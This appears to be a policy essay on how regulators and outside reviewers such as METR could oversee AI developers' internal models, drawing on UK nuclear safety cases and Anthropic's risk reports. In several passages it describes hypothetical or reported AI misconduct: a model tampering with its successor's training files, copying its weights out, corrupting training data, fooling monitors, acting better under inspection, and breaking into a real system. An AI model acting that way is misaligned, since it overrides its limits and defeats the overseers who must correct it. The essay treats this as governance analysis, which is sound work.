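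The AI Office does not have to approve these reports, but since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, require a developer to reduce a risk, and order the developer to withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Two months before those powers began, the Commission still had to negotiate for access to models. PPC Land reports that it obtained access to Mythos through an agreement with Anthropic.

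This system is not well suited to internal use. The underlying law, the AI Act, applies to models that companies place on the European market, and its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then. A developer has to consider internal risks when it reports on a model it sells, but it could argue that the law does not cover a model like Model 2 at all, because it never intends to sell it. Ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would also have no effect if the model was never on the market.

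The Trump administration's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. LawAI, a legal research group, wants mandatory reporting combined with powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments. This combination seems right, because a regulator whose only account of an incident comes from the company learns only what the company chooses to tell it.

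### How Britain regulates nuclear operators

British nuclear regulation is an example of a full system of review. A company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear site, and one of the licence's 36 standard conditions requires the company to have proper arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. The company writes the safety case itself because its engineers know the plant best.

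Suppose the operator wants to change how it cools a reactor. Its engineers write a safety case for the change, and colleagues who had no part in that work assess it. These assessors normally report through a separate line of management, so the project's own boss can't quietly overrule them. If the change is serious enough, the case then goes to the operator's nuclear safety committee, which has at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of the company's operations. The committee only gives advice, but the company must tell the ONR if it intends to reject that advice and explain why.

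The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then decides whether to permit the change. Its inspectors pick the parts of the argument that matter most or look weakest, question the engineers and sometimes commission their own analysis, but they don't repeat all the operator's calculations. The ONR can refuse permission, ask for more evidence or attach conditions. It can also order an operator to shut down a plant or process that is already running.

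Operators of UK nuclear sites sort each proposed change by how bad the consequences could be if the safety argument were wrong, and send only the most serious changes to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The ONR inspects the sorting, since an operator could otherwise avoid review by classifying every change as minor.

In March 2018 EDF, the operator of the Hunterston B nuclear power station in Scotland, shut down one of its reactors for an inspection, which found more cracks in the graphite core than the existing safety case allowed. EDF wrote a new case, and the reactor stayed off while the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assessed it. In August 2020 the ONR let the reactor restart, but only for about six months of operation. EDF lost more than two years of electricity sales from that reactor. The ONR did not have to prove that the cracks were dangerous, because the burden was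 on EDF to show that they were not.

Much of this could carry over to AI developers, and some of it already exists in rough form. Anthropic's Stress-Testing team does roughly what the independent assessors do, and Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee could act as the safety committee. Neither company has to tell a regulator when its executives reject advice from internal critics. Requiring this would be easy and would make internal objections much harder to suppress.

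Sorting changes by their consequences would suit models that change every few days. In the invented case, the company could update the monitor's alert system after an internal check, but it would need the regulator's permission to let the model edit the files used to train its successor.

The comparison with nuclear regulation has limits. Nuclear inspectors can draw on well-understood physics and decades of operating records, and they don't have to worry that a cracked brick will behave better during an inspection, as an AI model might. Buhl and colleagues report that critics of safety cases worry about false assurance, because adequate cases are very hard to write and equally hard to review. Official permission could make this worse by giving a weak argument the state's authority. A regulator who is unsure could partly address the problem as was done at Hunterston, by permitting limited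 operation for a short period and then reviewing the case again.

### Expertise and speed

Governments have serious trouble hiring people who could earn far more at a developer, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing leading technical talent into government despite lower salaries. A regulator could also pay outside groups to do some of the work, as long as its own staff understood enough to challenge the results.

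Government reviewers may become as short of money as they are of staff. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises UK AISI's finding that cheap tests can understate a model's capabilities and that the most informative tests may be expensive. A regulator that could afford only cheap tests would tend to approve too many safety cases. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates, and AI developers could afford to fund their regulator in the same way.

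Speed is a harder problem, because a review as long as Hunterston's would outlast several generations of models. Even for reactors, a British government taskforce concluded in 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complex, slow and costly. METR noted in its submission that delays can postpone the benefits of a harmless system and can leave a dangerous ability undiscovered, and therefore unsecured, for longer.

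The best way to limit delays from government review is to send the regulator few safety cases and require developers to prepare for review early. Inspectors who already know a company's monitoring and have read its last safety case could concentrate on what has changed. They would still sometimes take weeks over a decision that the company wanted in a day, but that delay seems reasonable for a model that might sabotage the training of its successor.

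### Political pressure

Governments can also misuse the power to review. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that if officials vet models before release, they can extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on approval. Officials who begin by setting conditions about safety could later set conditions about what a model may say.

Events in June gave this worry a practical basis. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary and linked it to the administration's long feud with the company, which had insisted on limits to military use of Claude. The motive is unproven, but officials can't easily rebut the suspicion if they publish neither their criteria nor their evidence.

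Governments can also influence reviewers through appointments. Transformer reported in April that the Commerce Department had selected Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then dropped him during his first days of paperwork. It reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, instead. Fall may do the job well, but a reviewer whom ministers can replace so easily will find it hard to give a verdict they dislike.

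Governments are also customers, and an agency that wants a powerful model for its own work may be reluctant to conclude that nobody should run it. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, and its director decides which models the June order covers.

A law could reduce these dangers by requiring a published standard and written reasons for decisions, giving companies a right of appeal, and protecting the head of the regulator from dismissal. Companies could then challenge a decision made out of spite. These protections would not stop a determined government, but the United States now has official pressure without them, which seems worse.

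### Capture and leaks

A regulator can also become too friendly with the companies it oversees, as bank supervisors in New York did before the financial crisis. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its research leaders have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cooling-off periods make as much sense for UK AISI as for METR.

UK AISI's dependence on developers' goodwill is probably a bigger problem than its leaders' professional backgrounds. Because it needs developers' permission to examine future models, it has a reason to be tactful about the ones it has already seen. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

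Governments should also avoid asking one body to both promote and restrain the industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to help British companies that test and certify AI win business. That is a respectable aim for a research institute, but it would conflict with the power to halt a client's most important project. The United States once had a commission that both promoted and regulated nuclear energy, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because of that conflict.

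A regulator would hold secrets from every developer at once, and governments are not obviously better than companies at protecting them. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and The Straits Times reported that the prime minister saw evidence that AI had assisted the attack. Developers may also fear that a foreign government would pass their training methods to a rival in its own country.

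Officials can limit the damage from a leak by collecting less information. They rarely need a copy of a model's weights to judge a safety case. Inspectors could read the most sensitive records on the company's own machines, as outside evaluators working inside developers can. Allied governments could share findings about a model without sharing the model itself. Inspectors would still remember a good deal of what they read, but AI companies already face a similar risk when engineers leave for other AI companies.

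## When review happens and who can stop the use

Even a reviewer with full access and the legal power to halt a model's use can act too late. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use after a 24-hour internal review, while METR's outside reviews have taken one to several months. The longer staff have already been using the model, the less a review can prevent.

### Before, during and after use

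If someone has to approve a model before staff can use it widely, a refusal prevents all the harm that wide use could cause. But reviewers have the least evidence at this point, because nobody has yet watched the model do ordinary work. They also can't judge it without someone running it, for example by giving it tasks to see whether it would tamper with its successor's training. "Before use" therefore means before most staff get access, and the testing needs its own precautions.

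Reviewers who work while the model is in use can read real logs. In the invented case of the overnight research runs, they might notice in the first week that the model keeps trying to open its successor's training files. The company could stop the runs that day, but it could not take back a copy of the weights that the model had already sent elsewhere. Under the plan SE Gyges quotes from Anthropic's chief executive, embedded evaluators would also examine training pipelines and processes, so they might catch some problems before a model is finished.

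After harm has occurred, a reviewer can only help to repair it and prevent a repeat. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. According to Anthropic, all four of its known incidents of this kind happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. If staff had noticed the January incident at the time, they could have fixed the misconfiguration before any later incident. Anthropic notified everyone affected, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made within a month of reporting the first three incidents.

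A problem discovered late can also change the risk assessment for an earlier period. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic retroactively revised its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk after it found the eleven-month gap in its filters. The revision could not undo the exposure during those months.

Some damage gets harder to repair over time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software and to generate training data for other models. Suppose a reviewer discovered in November that an internal model had been corrupting training data since July. The company would have to work out which newer models had learned from that data, and might have to retrain them. It could identify those models only if it had recorded which model produced which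 data.

### Anthropic's triggers and deadlines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an external review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if Anthropic has removed so much that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this definition. Anthropic decides whether a model has passed the threshold. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

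A model passes the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI itself has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, better methods and more computing power together start out multiplying effective computing power by 9 each year. At twice that pace, the company would make two years of progress in one, so effective computing power would grow about 81-fold in a year.

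When an external review is compulsory, Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust. It asks them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. Even if everyone meets these deadlines, the comments could arrive 37 days after the board gets the report, by which time the chief executive and the RSO will have approved it. Anthropic says it may later require external reviews to be complete before the board and the trust consider a report.

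A different deadline applies to a new internal model. If Anthropic finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must write and publish an analysis within 30 days of that finding, however long staff have been using the model. For example, staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic published its risk analysis 42 days later, on 7 April. Under the current rule, that would have been on time if Anthropic had reached its finding on 10 March.

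None of these rules requires outside review before internal use. Google DeepMind comes closer by promising safety case reviews for some large internal deployments, but its own staff carry them out.

Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models past the threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their level of protection before it goes ahead.

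These promises don't cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that leaves the decision with the company.

### The August 2026 report as a timeline

The dates for Anthropic's second Risk Report show how far an outside review can lag behind the models it covers:

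- **8 July:** Version 3.4 of the policy takes effect, with a revised automated-research threshold.
- **15 July:** This is the coverage date, and the report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on this day, including Model 2.
- **14 August, day 30:** Anthropic publishes the report.
- **20 October, day 97:** METR publishes its review of the misalignment section.
- **5 November, day 113:** METR publishes its review of the automated-research section.

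The policy allows at most 30 days between the coverage date and publication, and Anthropic used all of them. METR's reviews came 67 and 83 days after publication. The 30-day request for comments did not strictly apply, because Anthropic had concluded that its models were below the threshold at which it must obtain a review. If the request had applied from the day of publication, METR's comments would have been due on 13 September.

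Day 97 also understates how long staff had been using Model 2, since they already had it on the coverage date. METR had turned to a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before either review came out, and summarised its tests on 22 September (METR, 2026). Outsiders can work faster when the question is narrow. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and asked only whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research, without assessing its alignment.

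Anthropic also changed the threshold on 8 July, clarifying that a model would not pass it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and has been hard to define. That is reasonable, but a developer that can redefine the trigger for outside review a week before a report's coverage date has a lot of control over whether it needs that review.

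Whether 113 days is a long time depends on how fast models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR that the length of task the best public models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it, and a model counts as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. If the trend held, that length grew by a factor of about 1.85 between the coverage date and METR's October review, and had slightly more than doubled by its November review.

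By the time METR published its last verdict on the July models, the best public models were probably about one doubling ahead of the best in July. This is a good reason not to apply a low-risk verdict on the July models to the November models.

The comparison does not show that the risk doubled. A model that can finish a 20-hour programming task instead of a 10-hour one is not necessarily twice as likely to sabotage anything, and the company may have improved its monitoring in the meantime. The trend describes public models in general, whereas one company's internal models may not improve for two months and then improve a lot in a day. METR's information was also more recent than the coverage date suggests, because Anthropic kept giving it evidence until late October for its separate study of how fast research was accelerating.

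The delay matters most when a model is close to a limit. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but could not say so publicly until November.

### Three ways to schedule a review

Developers could write a separate safety case for each model, submit to periodic reviews of the whole company, or get advance approval for any model that stays within stated limits. Each approach has to work when capability jumps suddenly and when developers urgently need to use a new model for safety research.

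Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 covered a single model. METR (2026) received it on 11 February and published its reviews of the original and revised versions on 12 March, 29 days later. A 30-day review is therefore feasible for a focused argument about a model similar to its predecessors.

Requiring a separate safety case for each new model should handle a sudden jump in capability well. But staff can also make an old model much more capable by giving it better tools or running hundreds of copies together, so a big change in how staff use a model should also require a new case.

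Requiring a safety case for each model works badly when safety research is urgent. Suppose a new model has found a way to deceive the company's monitors, and the only way to study the problem is to run that model. If researchers had to wait a month for permission, they would lose time they could have spent fixing the monitors for everyone else. The company would need an exception for a small team on isolated machines, and someone would have to make sure it wasn't widened.

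METR designed its *Frontier Risk Report* on four developers as a review of whole companies, to be repeated periodically whether or not anyone released a model. This lets reviewers examine how models, tools and monitoring interact, which is easy to miss in an argument about one model. The review also doesn't delay research, because staff can keep using their models during it.

Periodic review can miss a sudden jump in capability. METR's assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview in the second week. If the company had done so three weeks later, the assessment would have missed the model, and METR had only tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start small unauthorised operations inside a company but could not make them hard to shut down. It expected this to change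 substantially within months, so the finding was likely to be out of date before the next round.

More frequent reviews would help only up to a point. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to as long as six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Outside reviewers, who are fewer, would face the same problem.

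Under advance approval, a reviewer would accept an argument that covers any future model meeting certain conditions. Anthropic tried a version of this in its 2025 pilot. METR notes that the company meant its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply also to future models within a specified scope. For the overnight research runs, the conditions might be that the new model scores no higher than a set level on tests of autonomous work, has the same tools and eight-hour limit, and that the monitor still catches at least 94% of the harmful commands the new model writes. Staff could start using a new model the same day it met all of these conditions.

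This is the best of the three for urgent safety research. The reviewer can also approve emergency conditions in advance, such as a list of named researchers, machines with no outside connection, and a ban on using anything the model produces to train another model.

Whether advance approval can handle a sudden jump in capability depends on how well the company measures its models. Anthropic's models have reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests of automated research, so a limit based on those scores could not distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Anthropic once required a sixfold safety margin in its testing, then dropped the figure in 2024 because it thought the science was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. Cotra argues that it is still hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. Advance approval should therefore expire quickly,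 perhaps after three months, and lapse at once if a test stops distinguishing between models.

Advance approval, separate safety cases and whole-company reviews work better together than alone. Advance approval could cover the many small changes developers make to their models, as long as each model stayed within set limits. A model that broke one of those limits would need a separate case. A whole-company review once or twice a year could check whether the limits were still sensible and whether staff were respecting them. The main difficulty is that someone independent has to be able to see the test results, or the company could quietly decide that every new model falls within the limits.

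### When a reviewer objects

A reviewer can respond to a weak safety case by publishing the objection, taking it to the board, or asking for restrictions on use or a complete halt.

Anthropic's policy lets reviewers publish their disagreements, as long as they leave out confidential information. In the dispute over the February Risk Report, METR published both its original review and an updated one after Anthropic had prepared changes in response to the criticism. It promised another update if changes to the final public text affected its opinion. Readers got a better argument and could see what had been wrong with the first one, and nobody had to stop using a model in the meantime.

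Publication does not settle the November disagreement about the early warning threshold. External review is compulsory only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that the model has not, it does not have to get the review that might correct the mistake. A simple fix would be to treat the threshold as crossed whenever a qualified reviewer finds it plausible that the model has crossed it, until the board gives written reasons for deciding otherwise.

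Anthropic's policy also gives an outside reviewer no direct way to reach the board. Any outside comments available before approval go to the chief executive and the RSO. They then have to send the directors and trustees their decision, the report and the internal comments, but they don't have to send the outside comments. The directors can read a review once it is public, but a reviewer who finds something alarming on the tenth day may have no better option than to email the people who wrote the report. Reviewers should be able to write to the board directly, and the board should have to answer within a few days. The directors should say which objections they accept, what they will do about them, and who is responsible if they go ahead anyway.

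Restricting the use is often the best temporary answer. If a reviewer doubts that the monitor would catch tampering with training files, the company can remove the model's access to those files and let the overnight runs continue. If the reviewer doubts the monitor as a whole, the company could move the runs to the daytime, when an engineer can watch them. A developer is much more likely to accept these restrictions quickly than to switch off its best model, and the restrictions give both sides time to repeat the disputed test.

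Restrictions don't help when the worry is that the model can get around them, so the company then has to stop using the model. At present, management or the board can order this, and a government can in some circumstances, but METR cannot.

A company could give outside reviewers some power to stop the use through a contract. It could agree to cut off access within an hour if the reviewer reports certain findings, such as evidence that a model has copied its weights or altered another model's training, or that the monitor was off for more than a day. Only the board could restore access, after hearing from the reviewer. A company could still break the contract, but its executives would find that harder to justify than ignoring advice.

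Two competent reviewers may also disagree. If one approves the overnight runs and the other does not, the company shouldn't be allowed to choose the answer it prefers. It could keep the stricter reviewer's conditions in place and ask each reviewer what test result would change their mind. If they name the same test, the company can run it. If no result would change either reviewer's mind, they probably disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and more testing would waste time.

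### Delay and the wrong approval

Waiting keeps researchers, including some who work on safety, from using a better tool. It may also let careless rivals gain ground, as Anthropic fears.

A short wait delays research less than it seems to, because staff can keep using the previous model. Anthropic called Model 2 a noticeable improvement on its public model Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though not as big a leap as Mythos Preview had been. If going back to Mythos 5 would have slowed research by a tenth, a 30-day wait would have set it back about three days, and waiting 113 days for METR's last review would have set it back about eleven. Waiting for a model that was a much bigger improvement would delay research more, but wrongly approving that model would probably be more dangerous too.

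Developers can also tolerate some delay. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. This suggests that a wait of a few weeks may be feasible, though it doesn't prove that either company could wait 113 days for every model.

As a rough rule, waiting for the review is worthwhile if *p* × *q* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that using the model during the waiting period leads to a catastrophe, *q* is the chance that the review would prevent it, *H* is the harm, and *D* is the cost of the delay. For example, if a month's delay costs $50 million, the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and the review has a 50% chance of preventing it, the company should wait whenever *p* is above one in 10,000.

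Those figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. METR and Anthropic describe the risk in words such as "low", which could mean a probability on either side of one in 10,000. The formula still shows why a company is likely to not wait long enough. The company bears all of *D*, but it can't lose more than it is worth. If it counts only its own losses, it will use a value of *H* that is far too small.

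It also matters which mistakes the company can reverse. It can recover from an unnecessary month's delay, and it can fix many wrong approvals by withdrawing access and repairing the damage, but it may never be able to recover stolen weights or find every effect of corrupted training data. In the overnight case, the model could start at once on work in which it can't make permanent changes, with read-only access and no connection to its successor's files. The rest would wait for the reviewer. Those limits would stay in place if the review ran late, which would give the company a good reason to answer the reviewer's questions quickly and to help pay for more reviewers.
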